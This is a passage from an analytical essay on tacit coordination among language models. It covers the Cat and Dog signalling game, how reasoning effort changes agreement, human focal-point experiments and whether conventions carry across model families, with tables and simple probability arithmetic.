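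These problems make it hard to say how much better Gemini is than the other models, and hard to tell intended matches from accidental ones. But they don't explain the games in which two copies of a model chose different words. Most models failed this way often enough, especially in mutual ignorance, that the overall conclusion probably holds.

### When a signal is worth sending

The game of Cat and Dog avoids part of this problem, because its payoffs give a reason for the recommended choice. Alice, who has seen the animal, can signal to Bob with the light for free or give up 5 points to remove the wall. Bob then guesses, and the pair gains 10 points if he is right or loses 10 if he is wrong. The full rules also let either player bail. If Alice bails, the pair gets 1 point and the game ends. If Bob bails instead of guessing, the pair gets 0.5.

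Suppose Bob will always guess when Alice uses the light, and let p be the probability that he reads it as she meant it. Signalling then earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 if Bob correctly names the animal he can see, so signalling is better only if 20p − 10 > 5, which means p > 0.75. If Alice has no idea which convention Bob uses, p is 0.5.

Bob's threshold is much lower than Alice's. When he sees the light, the wall is still standing and his only alternative to guessing is 0.5 points, so he should guess whenever he is more than 52.5 percent confident. At 60 percent confidence, Bob should therefore guess, even though Alice should not signal at that level.

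Alice also has to consider that a cautious Bob might bail. If he bails with probability b, her signal is worth 0.5b + (1 − b)(20p − 10). When b is one half, signalling beats the safe fallback only if p is above 0.975. If he bails more than about 53 percent of the time, signalling can't beat the fallback even if they share a convention.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game and a training method that solves it. Agents trained this way treat a partner's past moves as if they had been random, but expect sensible moves from then on. Bob therefore learns nothing from the light, because a random Alice would use it the same way for either animal, so he bails. But if he can see the animal, he names it. Alice expects both reactions and removes the wall. Ten agents trained separately with this method scored 5 with each other, while ten trained by ordinary self-play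 scored 10 in about half of the pairings and lost 10 in the rest. Agents built on a cognitive hierarchy did badly for a different reason. A level-1 Alice assumes that Bob will guess at random even when he can see the animal, so she bails for 1 point.

### What more reasoning effort did

Hayler and colleagues explained the pairing to the models and told them to aim for a high score with other models. They then varied reasoning effort in two smaller models, running 100 games at each setting. The table gives average scores with standard errors. Always removing the wall would score 5.

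| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.23 ± 0.56 | 0.97 ± 0.81 | 0.86 ± 0.91 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.20 ± 0.98 | −0.75 ± 0.99 | 0.41 ± 0.99 |

Nearly all of GPT-5 mini's drop came between low and medium effort. The drop from low to high effort is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, so it is probably real. We would expect a drop of roughly this size if the model removed the wall in two thirds of games at low effort and one sixth at high effort, and guessed blindly in the rest. Hayler and colleagues found that these models were more likely to assume a shared convention existed when they used more effort.

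Grok 4.1 Fast's scores fell and then rose, and the largest change was only about 1.4 standard errors. The size of the standard errors implies that nearly every game ended with a gain or loss of 10, so Grok hardly ever removed the wall at any setting. More effort could therefore hardly have made things worse.

Hayler and colleagues call these cross-play scores, but Grok's score at medium effort is identical to the one they report for self-play, so each model probably played with a copy of itself.

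They prompted three newer and larger models repeatedly from the same point in the game and measured how often Alice removed the wall. For these models, more effort had the opposite effect.

| Model | Low effort (percent) | Medium effort (percent) | High effort (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 13 | 74 |
| Grok 4.5 | 26 | 46 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 | 11 |

Claude's change is far too large to be noise. Grok's rate rose clearly between low and medium effort and then levelled off. GPT-5.6 Sol's change is small, a little under two standard errors. Even at high effort, it used the light about nine times out of ten.

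These rates measure something different from the scores in the previous table. A model that always uses the light may still succeed with its own copy. If Claude at low effort turned the light on for every cat and off for every dog, and read it the same way when playing Bob, two copies would earn 10 points each time. They would then lose 5 of those points by switching to the safe fallback. The fallback is still the better choice with an unfamiliar partner, which the prompt asked the models to prepare for.

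Grok 4.5 also played five games with its own copy and averaged exactly 0, with a standard error of 4.18. This fits two games in which Alice removed the wall, one in which Bob understood the light, and two in which he misread it. These results give no sign that its copies share a convention, though five games are too few to prove much.

Newer or larger models weren't consistently better. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time, far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned the light on, while the much smaller Qwen3-14B removed the wall more than 95 percent of the time. Google's newer model did better than its predecessor. Gemini 3 Pro kept to "light on" for cat, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in each of the 20 games it played as Alice, so it must have removed the wall every time.

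The effect of reasoning effort may depend on whether a model reasons enough to check its first idea. A little reasoning is enough to produce a convention, but checking whether Bob would think of the same one takes more. This would explain why GPT-5 mini did worse with more effort and Claude Opus 5 did better, but nobody has tested it directly.

### Switching the reasoning off

Hayler and colleagues also tested direct answers, using open-weight models whose internal probabilities they could read. They gave each model the game with chain of thought disabled, calculated the probability it assigned to each legal action, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1.

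Two models, OLMo-3-32B-Think and Qwen3-14B, played very well when they could reason. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they bailed if they saw only a signal, which is the policy that off-belief learning produces. With reasoning disabled, both played much worse.

This is some of the most direct evidence that written reasoning can help in such a game, because it compares each model with itself. It suggests that the models didn't already have "remove the wall" ready as a first response. But both were trained to reason before they answer, so disabling reasoning puts them in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained to answer directly might do better than these two did without reasoning. Two models are also too few to show how common the effect is.

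Hayler and colleagues also compared the models' chains of thought with the explanations the models gave alongside their actions. The two closely matched, which the researchers took as a sign that the reasoning faithfully reflects how the models decide. This conclusion seems too strong, because a model could write the same justification twice without that justification having determined its choice. The models also played worse without reasoning, which is better evidence that the chain of thought contributed something.

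### The same game with other words

If a model derives its answer from the payoffs, renaming the actions shouldn't change that answer. Hayler and colleagues kept the payoffs the same but replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light in one version, and translated the whole description into German in another.

The GPT models, except GPT-5 mini, removed the wall more often with the coloured lights. This may be because "on" can seem to stand for one of the animals in a way that "red" does not, so the coloured lights made it easier to recognise that there was no convention to rely on. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast kept sending uninformative signals.

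Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, which had done best in the original game, removed the wall less often after the change. Qwen3-14B bailed more often as Alice, and even more often in German. Bailing is a strange choice here because removing the wall is worth more than 1 point unless Alice thinks Bob would misname an animal in plain sight more than one time in five.

These models had therefore not worked out a policy from the payoffs alone. They seemed to need reasoning to succeed in the original version, but some of that success depended on how the version was worded. An answer reached by reasoning can be fragile if features irrelevant to the argument for it also influence the model.

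### A partner that is an identical copy

Signalling might be reasonable with one kind of partner, an identical copy. If Alice knows that Bob is an identical copy of herself and she has a stable idea of what the light naturally means, p should be well above 0.75. Hayler and colleagues tested this by telling the models that an identical instance of themselves was playing the other role.

The models became more willing to signal, but the signals were poor. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5 percent of cases, down from about 75 percent. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of the animal. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think went from removing the wall more than 95 percent of the time to about half the time when the animal was a dog. As Bob, the models guessed more often where they had previously bailed.

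Turning the light on for both animals can't work with any partner, because the light then carries no information. A model could easily make this mistake by choosing a convention after it has seen the animal. If Alice sees a cat, it may seem natural to switch on the light to announce the cat, but it may seem just as natural to do the same for a dog if she sees one. To avoid this, she has to ask what she would have done if she had seen the other animal.

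A model has to address this question when it writes a complete strategy. When Hayler and colleagues had five models write programs that covered both roles, a program playing with itself averaged 9.75 points out of 10. Programs that GPT-5.2 wrote on separate occasions averaged 9.54 with each other, and Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 10. Each of these averages comes from only three pairs of programs, but they suggest that GPT-5.2 does have a fairly stable convention when it has to write one down for both roles. But Claude Opus 4.5's separately written programs averaged −7.5 with each other, so they mostly used opposite conventions.

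Knowing that a partner is identical seems to help more in ordinary matching games. Sinishaw and colleagues told all thirteen of their models that the other player was running the same model. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached or came close to it in four. But several open-weight models did very badly when the two players had to choose different actions. The models were always told about their partner, so the experiment can't show how much of the success came from knowing it. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which mostly concerns games where the players' interests conflict, reports that telling models how similar their partner is affects different models in drastically different ways.

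In a matching game, two copies can succeed by giving the same response to the same prompt. Alice and Bob get different prompts and have different jobs, so their similarity helps only if each can work out what the other would do in the other's situation.

A little feedback makes this much easier. Hayler and colleagues also ran a ten-round version in which coloured levers replaced the animals and shapes replaced the light. Revealing the right lever every time would earn 50 points. In self-play, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. The same Grok model averaged a negative score in the single-round game. Once players have seen what a signal meant, they can rely on that precedent and no longer need to derive a convention.

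### Could the models have remembered the answer?

*Off-Belief Learning* described Cat and Dog in 2021, with the same payoffs, and recommended removing the wall. A model trained on that paper might recognise the game and repeat the answer. In that case the game wouldn't be unprecedented, and a high rate of removing the wall would be evidence of recall.

This objection can't explain the failures. If anything, training on the solution should have helped the models, so GPT-5.6 Sol's low rate is more surprising if its training text included the paper. The objection matters mainly for the successes of Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two small open-weight models.

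The other tests give conflicting evidence on whether these successes came from memory or reasoning. Claude never removed the wall at low effort, so the answer can't have been its automatic response to the description. But a longer chain of thought also gives a model more time to recall where it has seen a game before, so effort could help memory as well as reasoning. OLMo-3-32B-Think and Qwen3-14B played worse without reasoning, which could be explained in the same two ways. They also played worse after relabelling, as one would expect if they had partly recognised the original wording. The GPT models improved after the same change, which is hard to explain by memory of the published game.

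The word-matching game is less exposed to this problem because its lists were new. A model could still recall general lessons such as "look for common ground" or "choose the odd one out", but it would have to decide which one suits what the players know.

Changing the payoffs in Cat and Dog would be a better check than changing the words. If removing the wall took away 9.8 points, the pair would end up with only 0.2, so without a shared convention Alice would do better to bail for 1 point. A model that calculated the payoffs would bail, while one that had memorised the published solution would still remove the wall.

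## Why more deliberation can lower agreement

Suppose two copies of a model have to match on one of four cities. When they answer directly, each names Paris with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1, so they agree with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 52 percent. Now suppose each copy reasons first and then follows one of three sensible rules at random, such as "first in alphabetical order", "furthest north" or "largest population". If every rule names a different city, the copies agree only when they pick the same rule, so agreement falls to 33 percent.

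These numbers are only an illustration. With five equally unfamiliar symbols, direct answers would agree 20 percent of the time. The same kind of reasoning would raise agreement to 33 percent if it led to three equally likely rules that each named a different symbol, and to (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 56 percent, if two of the rules named the same symbol.

| Illustrative agreement (percent) | Neither reasons | One reasons | Both reason |
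|---|---|---|---|
| Four cities, three rules that disagree | 52 | 30 | 33 |
| Five symbols, three rules that disagree | 20 | 20 | 33 |
| Five symbols, two of the rules coincide | 20 | 20 | 56 |

The 30 percent figure holds only if one of the rules leads to Paris. If none does, a player who reasons and a player who doesn't will agree 10 percent of the time.

Reasoning changes how choices are distributed, and it raises agreement only if the new distribution is more concentrated. It should therefore tend to lower agreement when recall concentrates choices on one option and raise it when recall spreads them evenly. Suppose there are four options and three rules that each pick a different option. If the options other than the favourite share the remaining direct answers equally, reasoning lowers agreement when the favourite gets more than half of the direct answers and raises it when the favourite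 gets less than half.

The prediction assumes that reasoning leads a player away from Paris. She might instead conclude that everyone else will say Paris, and if 90 percent of players reached that conclusion and answered accordingly, pairs of players would agree at least 81 percent of the time. This may be why reasoning lowered agreement so little, on average, for large models with familiar options.

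Some results from Ballestero and colleagues loosely fit the prediction. Among nine of their sixteen models, ranging from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-R1, the five that agreed least with their own copies when any answer would do (37 to 68 percent) all gained at least 10 points when asked to match. The four that agreed most (69 to 92 percent) gained nothing or lost up to 10 points. But a model that starts at 92 percent has little room to improve, and GPT-4o gained without writing any reasoning, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

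### Extra rules and stray associations

The simplest way reasoning can spread out choices is by bringing more rules to mind. A player who has thought of only one rule will follow it. After another minute she may have thought of four, and her partner will find her harder to predict unless she also has a good way to choose among them.

The clearest evidence that an extra rule can do harm comes from an experiment with people. In *Does Focality Depend on the Mode of Cognition?*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Luini (2018) had 138 students in Siena choose among three colours, numbers, shapes or letters. Students earned €2 for choosing the most popular option in their session. In the last four of eight games, symbols stood in the corners of the screen and one option appeared twice. This gave players a new rule to consider, "choose the one that appears twice". The repeated option was never one that people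 had favoured without the cue.

A third of the students had six seconds to choose. Another third had to wait ten seconds, choose, and then write a few lines explaining why. The rest had no such constraints. Without the cue, all three groups chose in much the same way. With the cue, the hurried students were hardly more likely to choose the repeated option, while the other two groups chose it more often, especially the students who had to explain their choice.

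The cue made two unconstrained students about 21 percentage points less likely to agree. It drew some of them away from the old favourite while others still chose it, so their choices split. When the cue was present, hurried students agreed about 7 points more often than unconstrained ones. Having to write an explanation changed what people chose but did not significantly affect how often they agreed.

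This is close to what one would expect from the arithmetic, since thinking made no difference until there was a second rule to consider. If all the students had followed the new rule, they would have agreed every time. The explanations are an imperfect parallel to a chain of thought, because the students wrote them after choosing.

Stray associations could also lower agreement. An association is a fact about one option, unlike a rule such as alphabetical order, which applies to all of them. A long chain of thought can turn up many associations, so two copies of a model could settle on different ones. The best-known example in a model is GPT-oss-120B choosing red because of a Nottingham football club, though it isn't clear that this lowered agreement. Cobben and colleagues found that models matched more often when the stories around their games were removed, so irrelevant detail can apparently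 lead two copies to choose differently. But they didn't vary how much the models reasoned, so the evidence for this mechanism is weak.

### When only some players notice the better answer

Reasoning can also lower agreement by leading some players to a better answer that others miss. For example, two players might try to pick the same sector of a disc with two black sectors and three white ones, where one white sector lies between the two black ones. Each player sees the disc at a random rotation and from either side, so the only sector both can identify for certain is the white one between the black ones. A less observant player notices only that black is the rarer colour and picks one of the black sectors.

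Suppose a share v of players notices the special white sector and chooses it, and everyone else picks a black sector at random. Two players then match with probability

v² + (1 − v)²/2.

If no players notice the special sector, they match half the time. The match rate falls to 33 percent if a third of players notice it, returns to 50 percent only when two thirds do, and reaches 100 percent when everyone does. Once more than a third of players choose the special sector, a player who has noticed it does best to choose it too. So when between one third and two thirds of players notice it, they agree less often than if nobody had, even though everyone acts sensibly.

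In the note by tbaylabs, a chain of thought lowered coordination in smaller Llama models and raised it in larger ones. This might be because a small model finds the better answer only some of the time, but nobody has checked.

Sitzia and Zheng (2019), in *Group behaviour in tacit coordination games with focal points*, used this disc to test whether people coordinate better if they discuss the problem first. Forty-eight people played alone, and another hundred played in groups of two. The members of a group each suggested a choice, then talked in a chat box until they agreed. Each group had to match another group's choice, and the groups couldn't communicate with each other.

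Thirty-five percent of individuals chose the special sector, compared with 58 percent of groups. If a group finds the answer whenever either member would have found it alone, the expected share would be 1 − 0.65², which is also 58 percent. The chats suggest that this is roughly what happened. In twenty groups, one member suggested the special sector and the other suggested something else, and seventeen of these groups chose the special sector. The chats show that most of the seventeen chose it because it was unique.

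The groups also played two other games. In one, players had to choose the same slice of a pie with one red slice and two white ones. In the other, they had to claim different discs, and each of the two discs lay close to one player. Some versions paid one player more than the other, depending on which way they coordinated. The table shows how often two randomly chosen individuals, or two groups, would have succeeded.

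| Game | Individuals (percent) | Groups (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Disc with five sectors, equal pay | 26 | 40 |
| Pie, equal pay | 70 | 96 |
| Pie, £5.10 for one and £5 for the other | 36 | 60 |
| Pie, £10 for one and £1 for the other | 32 | 31 |
| Two discs, equal pay | 73 | 88 |
| Two discs, £10 for one and £1 for the other | 48 | 30 |

Discussion helped in all three games with equal pay. In the pie game, most individuals had chosen the red slice, and groups still did much better. Deliberation therefore does not always hurt when one option is already prominent. But colour was the only feature that set one slice apart, so further thought could hardly produce a competing rule.

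Discussion reduced agreement in the two-disc game when the payoffs were £10 and £1. When players' nearby disc paid them only £1, 46 percent of individuals claimed it, compared with 24 percent of groups. The groups seem to have convinced themselves to hold out for more.

### Partners who reason equally well

In a pure coordination game, it often doesn't matter if one player takes more steps of level-k reasoning than the other, because the extra steps don't change the answer. The difference matters more when each step leads to a new answer.

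Battle of the Sexes is such a game. Ann may plan to insist on her favourite concert, then realise that Ben will probably insist on his and decide to give way. But Ben may be about to give way for the same reason, in which case she should insist after all. *Coordination and Sophistication* (Alaoui, Janezic and Penta, 2022) models where people stop reasoning. In its model, each step takes more effort than the last, and a player continues as long as the most she could gain from another step is worth at least the effort.

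Suppose a player's favourite concert is worth r to them, the other concert is worth 1, and going alone is worth nothing. If Ann plans to insist on her favourite, the most she could gain by changing her mind is 1, if Ben also insists on his. If she plans to give way, she could gain r by changing her mind, if Ben also gives way. She therefore has more reason to keep thinking when she plans to give way. If r is large enough and her reasoning never settles on one answer, she will stop only when she plans to insist.

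The outcome depends on what the players believe about each other. If they think they are equally good at reasoning, each acts on their own conclusion, so both insist and they fail to meet. If both believe that Ann reasons further, she expects Ben to stop at insisting, so she gives way and they meet at Ben's favourite. In this model, being thought the better reasoner puts Ann at a disadvantage, but the difference between the players helps them meet.

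To test this, Alaoui and colleagues gave students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona a reasoning test and told high and low scorers which group they were in. The students then played against someone from each group, with their favourite outcome worth either 51 or 70 and the other worth 50. When the favourite was worth 70, high scorers insisted on it 68 percent of the time against another high scorer but only 37 percent against a low scorer. Low scorers insisted on it 60 percent of the time against either group.

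A pair coordinates if one player insists and the other gives way. The shares of students who insisted imply these coordination rates:

| Pair | Favourite worth 51 (percent) | Favourite worth 70 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Two high scorers | 50 | 44 |
| Two low scorers | 50 | 48 |
| One of each | 54 | 53 |

Alaoui and colleagues emphasise that mixed pairs met much more often at the low scorer's favourite. But these pairs met less often at the high scorer's favourite, so the overall gain is modest. With the larger prize, two high scorers did slightly worse than two low scorers, though the difference is too small to show that sophistication itself did harm.

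Two copies of a language model reason equally well, so the theoretical model predicts that they will do badly in this game. Cobben and colleagues found that pairs of different language models did slightly better than pairs of copies. This is consistent with the prediction, but a shared habit of insisting could also explain it.

### Conventions that only one player holds

So far, the players have disagreed because their reasoning left them with too many possible answers, but they can also fail to coordinate because each is too sure of one answer. Alaoui and colleagues give the example of an American driver and a British driver who meet on a road without knowing each other's nationality. The American keeps right and the British driver keeps left, each assuming the other follows the same rule. They would collide every time, whereas two drivers who each tossed a coin would avoid each other half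 the time.

If the drivers learn each other's nationality, they lose their false confidence but still don't know which side to take. A safe fallback, such as stopping, then becomes attractive, whereas a driver who is still falsely confident would see no need for it.

Reasoning can create this kind of confidence as well as remove it. In Cat and Dog, more effort made GPT-5 mini more likely to assume a convention but made Claude Opus 5 more likely to choose the fallback. Models provide more direct evidence for this mechanism than for most of the others, because their written reasoning contains the mistaken assumption.

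### Failure to stop

In Alaoui and colleagues' model, people always stop reasoning eventually, because each step takes more effort than the last and the possible gain is limited. A language model has no similar deterrent to further reasoning unless its training or a limit on its output provides one. If every conclusion gives it a reason to reconsider, it may never answer.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025; later revised) reports this failure in a guessing game. Ten copies of a model each propose a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The copies aren't shown each other's guesses or told the size of the group. After each round, they are told only whether the total was too high or too low. The copies do best by adjusting in different ways, so this isn't a matching game. If they all react identically, the total swings between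 too low and too high.

Qwen3 often got caught in loops while reasoning about its next guess. Riedl describes three patterns:

- A copy learned that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, concluded that no whole number could be right, and reread the instructions. It didn't see that the other guesses had changed between rounds.
- A copy went back and forth between guessing the midpoint of the remaining range, which would be a good strategy for a single player, and adjusting to the others.
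- A copy tried to work out what the others were guessing, realised that it couldn't know, and started again. Sometimes it decided to treat the others as constant, which would have made the problem manageable.

Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity" and argues that it isn't an error of reasoning, because the model's output often described the situation correctly and even noted that the group was oscillating. That seems right for the third pattern but not for the first, where the model's conclusion was false. The loops persisted at a temperature of 1, so ordinary randomness in the choice of words wasn't enough to break them.

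The remedy was one added line that told the model to repeat its last guess if it re-evaluated that guess more than once. This made the runs more robust, but it is an arbitrary stopping rule and doesn't resolve the model's uncertainty. Riedl gives no count of the loops, so it's hard to say how common they were. Riedl tested an "Instruct" release of Qwen3, which Alibaba offered alongside a separate "Thinking" version, so the loops may have less to do with reasoning training than Riedl suggests.

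The same experiment tested whether it helps to tell models to think about their partners. In one condition, each copy had a persona, meaning an invented personality and background. Another condition kept the personas and added an instruction to consider what the others might do and how this would affect the group. The table shows how many of the 100 groups in each condition found the target.

| Model | Plain prompt (percent) | Persona (percent) | Persona and thinking about others (percent) |
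|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Adding the instruction lowered success in three of the four models. The drops for Qwen3 and the small Llama were each about two standard errors, and the other changes could easily be noise. In the main experiment, with GPT-4.1, thinking about the others made the groups' behaviour more stable and predictable, but overall success didn't differ significantly between the three conditions.

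### Less time and less attention

If deliberation spreads choices out, people should coordinate better when they have less time to deliberate. Poulsen and Sonntag (2019), in *Focality is Intuitive*, tested this by giving people in Vienna different amounts of time to choose between two cards, A and B. When both cards paid the same, 92 percent of people with 180 seconds chose A, as did 94 percent of those with 45 seconds. Two random players would have matched 85 percent of the time in the slower group and 88 percent in the faster one, which is not a meaningful difference. There was little room for an effect because nearly everyone chose A and even the faster group had enough time to think.

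In another version, matching on A paid €12 to one player and €10 to the other, and matching on B reversed the payments. Players who earned more from A chose it more often under time pressure. The share choosing A rose from 58 to 79 percent when the time limit fell from 180 to 45 seconds, and from 42 to 67 percent in a second experiment that compared 180 seconds with 15. Both increases were marginally significant. The other players' choices didn't change significantly.

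In the first experiment, overall coordination rose from 51 to 58 percent under time pressure, but Poulsen and Sonntag found no clear effect on the overall rate. In the second, it was 50 percent with more time and 48 percent with less. Less time mainly increased the share of successful matches that were on A.

Poulsen and Sonntag suggest that people notice the labels first and only later think about the money. A player who prefers B has two reasons to expect the partner to choose A: it comes first, and it pays the partner more. A player who prefers A has only the first reason, so further thought weakens this player's confidence in A more than the other's. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, by contrast, the player who disliked the first option began to resist it when the models reasoned. Both experiments indicate that thinking can weaken a label's pull when interests conflict, but they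 differ on which player it affects.

Limiting people's attention affects coordination differently from limiting their time. In *Working memory load impairs tacit coordination but not inter-brain EEG synchronization* (Newman, Cao and colleagues, 2024), 43 pairs tried to choose the same one of four unfamiliar abstract images, which each player saw in a separate random order. Between choices, players did either an easy number task or a harder one that required remembering the number from two trials earlier. The harder task lowered the share of matches by about 5 percentage points (standard error 2.5).

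So people seem to need some mental capacity to coordinate on unfamiliar material. But the pairs played 90 rounds of each version and saw each other's choice after every round. The harder task may have interfered with remembering the partner's choices rather than with working out an answer.

In *An Electrophysiological Model for Assessing Cognitive Load in Tacit Coordination Games*, Laufer, Mizrahi and Zuckerman (2022) argue more broadly that good coordinators deliberate more. They recorded the brain activity of ten students who were trying to coordinate by choosing the same word out of four, and used the ratio of two frequency bands as a measure of mental effort. Students who coordinated better showed more effort. Across the twelve games, however, students showed less effort when coordinating was easy, although the reported fit excludes three games as outliers.

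These two results are compatible if harder games require more effort and better players put more in. But ten people is a very small sample, and the experimenters measured effort without varying it, so students who cared more about the task might have both concentrated harder and coordinated better. This evidence is much weaker than that from the experiments that assigned people to different conditions.

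### Whether the human results apply to models

The findings from human studies are mixed. Discussion helped groups whose interests were aligned, and a competing task hurt pairs who faced unfamiliar images, which suggests that deliberation is useful. But in Siena, hurried players did better when a second cue competed with an established favourite. In Vienna, the time available did not affect how often people matched when pay was equal.

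Much of this conflict disappears if we compare the answers available in each task. Deliberation helped with the disc, where one answer was better than the others but hard to see. It made no difference to the choice between A and B, where nearly everyone already had the same answer, and it lowered agreement when it added a second plausible answer. This pattern fits the dispersion arithmetic reasonably well. The result from Laufer and colleagues fits less easily, because their words were familiar and the better players still seemed to work harder. The experiments also manipulated different things, such as time and attention. Someone with six seconds can still notice a pattern, while someone holding numbers in memory may have plenty of time but little attention.

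Two players of any kind agree less when thinking gives them different reasons, and this mechanism is probably the most useful part of the human evidence for models. The sizes of the effects are unlikely to carry over, because people differ in what they notice, while copies of one model given the same prompt differ mainly through random word choice. Extra rules should therefore reduce agreement less between copies than between people, unless a long chain of thought amplifies small random differences.

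Time pressure on people is also a poor analogue for a model answering directly, since even the hurried students in Siena could reason for a few seconds. Mental load is no better an analogue, because a model that writes out its reasoning can look back at all of it. The group experiment is more comparable to a model producing two answers independently, comparing the reasons for them and then choosing. The groups that solved the disc mostly did so because one member had seen the special sector and could explain to the other why it was the only one of its kind. A model that has already settled on a black sector in a single chain of thought has no independent second answer to provide that explanation.

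## Whether derived solutions carry over from one model family to another

Models that can't communicate may reason equally well but choose different answers. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, a page on a company's website, five models from different developers each had to pick a number from 1 to 5. They would all win if they picked the same number, and the prompt threatened to delete them all if any of them differed. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5 chose 3 because it is in the middle. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose 1 because it comes first. Gemini wrote that any number other than 1 needs an arbitrary justification, while Kimi wrote that 1 and 5 have no special claim to uniqueness.

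The poll is only an illustration, since each model answered once. But any of these models might have matched a copy of itself. Sinishaw and colleagues found that copies of one model did not do clearly worse in two-player games when they had more actions to choose from, but such results can't show whether a model from another developer would make the same choices.

### Programs that suit only their author

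Hayler and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement. Five models each wrote six programs for Cat and Dog, in which Alice can signal the animal with a light or use a safe fallback worth 5 points. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that their programs might play with other models' programs, and that incompatible conventions often cause failures. The table gives average scores, where 10 is the maximum.

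| Model that wrote the program | With itself | With another program by the same model | With other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Almost every program worked well with itself, because the same author had decided what Alice would signal and how Bob would read it. Pairs of programs from different models scored, on average, about what Bob would get by guessing blindly. If all the programs had used the safe fallback, every column would show 5.

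A little arithmetic helps with the middle column. Suppose one model's programs use "light on" for cat with probability a, and another model's do so with probability b. If nobody uses the fallback, the expected score between them is

10(2a − 1)(2b − 1).

For two programs by the same model, this becomes 10(2a − 1)², which can't be negative. The negative scores for Claude and DeepSeek must be partly bad luck, which is plausible because each comes from only three pairs of programs. Their true averages are probably close to zero, which would mean these models had no stable convention. This is a little surprising because the researchers set the temperature to 0, though most leading models still vary somewhat at that setting.

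The formula also shows why consistency can lower a model's score with other models. A model that picks its convention at random scores zero on average with any partner, while one that always uses the same convention scores very high with some partners and very low with others. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were the most consistent with themselves but had the lowest scores with other models.

Gemini and GPT-5.2 probably used opposite conventions. If they had shared one, they would have earned about 10 points with each other, and Gemini could have averaged −1.63 only by losing about 5.5 points per game with the other three models. Such heavy losses are unlikely because those three had no stable convention. If the two used opposite conventions, Gemini's average with the other three would be about 1.2, which is much closer to what we would expect.

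### Two ways to put a light in order

Most of the models derived their conventions by putting the animals in order, putting the two states of the light in order, and pairing them up. These models all put cat before dog, but some put "on" before "off", so "light on" meant cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so "light off" meant cat.

Hayler and colleagues describe the first of these pairings as alphabetical, but "off" comes before "on" in the alphabet. The models that put "on" first were probably following the prompt, which mentions turning the light on before leaving it off. Alphabetical order would have given the same convention as reading the states as numbers.

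Language adds another complication, because translating the description into German reverses the alphabetical order of the animals. The effect on the convention depends on which of two common German words the translator uses for "on". With *an* and *aus*, "on" comes before "off", so the order of the light's states also reverses and "light on" still means dog, as in English. With *ein* and *aus*, "off" still comes first, so "light on" means cat. Two players could therefore both apply strict alphabetical order and still misunderstand each other.

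Models that played move by move, without writing a program, disagreed for other reasons. In the failed game between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, Gemini reasoned that an action usually goes with the first option and no action with the second, so the light meant cat. It had considered the guaranteed 5 points and concluded that it couldn't be sure of getting 10, but signalled anyway because a rational partner would probably also try for the 10. GPT-5.2 took the light as an active warning, which it called the natural convention, and guessed dog without considering bailing.

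Thinking more about the light would not necessarily have helped, because each had a sensible reason. Aharon and colleagues prove a simple version of this point, showing that a game has no single focal point for two players if each finds a different equilibrium much more salient.

The ten-round version of Cat and Dog shows the conflict between orderings more clearly. Players have to pair two levers, blue and red, with two signals, a square and a circle. The prompt lists the square first, but "circle" comes first alphabetically. Grok's most common kind of program followed the prompt's order and paired the square with blue, and Grok wrote that different models would probably infer the same thing. Gemini's most common program used alphabetical order, which Gemini preferred because it doesn't depend on how a prompt presents the options. DeepSeek's Alice instead revealed the lever in the first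 round, then used the square for "same as last time" and the circle for "changed".

Grok's and Gemini's programs scored a perfect 100 with other programs by the same model. With other models' programs, Grok's averaged 9.6 and Gemini's −5.9, although revealing the lever every round would have earned 50. Gemini had a good argument for using alphabetical order, since a player can't be sure that a partner sees the same list, but the argument helps only if the partner has also thought of it.

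### An ordering that does carry over

Tiny Hanabi is a small game named after the cooperative card game Hanabi. Two players each hold a card numbered 1 or 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees this choice before making their own. If both choose B, the pair earns 8 points whatever the cards are. To earn 10, the pair needs the first player to signal their card by choosing A or C and the second to read the signal correctly.

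In the original game, only one way of signalling always earns 10. Hayler and colleagues made a symmetrised version in which the players can use A for card 1 and C for card 2, or the reverse. This version therefore has the same structure as Cat and Dog, with two equally good conventions and a safe fallback.

This time the programs agreed. They averaged 9.87 with themselves and 9.53 with other programs, whether the same model or a different one wrote them. Nearly all of them must have paired A with 1 and C with 2.

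The labels seem to explain why this worked when Cat and Dog did not. The payoffs don't explain it, because they made signalling slightly harder to justify here. A misread signal earns nothing, so signalling is better than the safe 8 points only if the partner is more than 80 percent likely to understand it, compared with 75 percent in Cat and Dog. The next table shows the result of each way of ordering the labels.

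| Ordering | Cat and Dog: "light on" means | Ten-round version: blue goes with | Symmetrised Tiny Hanabi: card 1 goes with |
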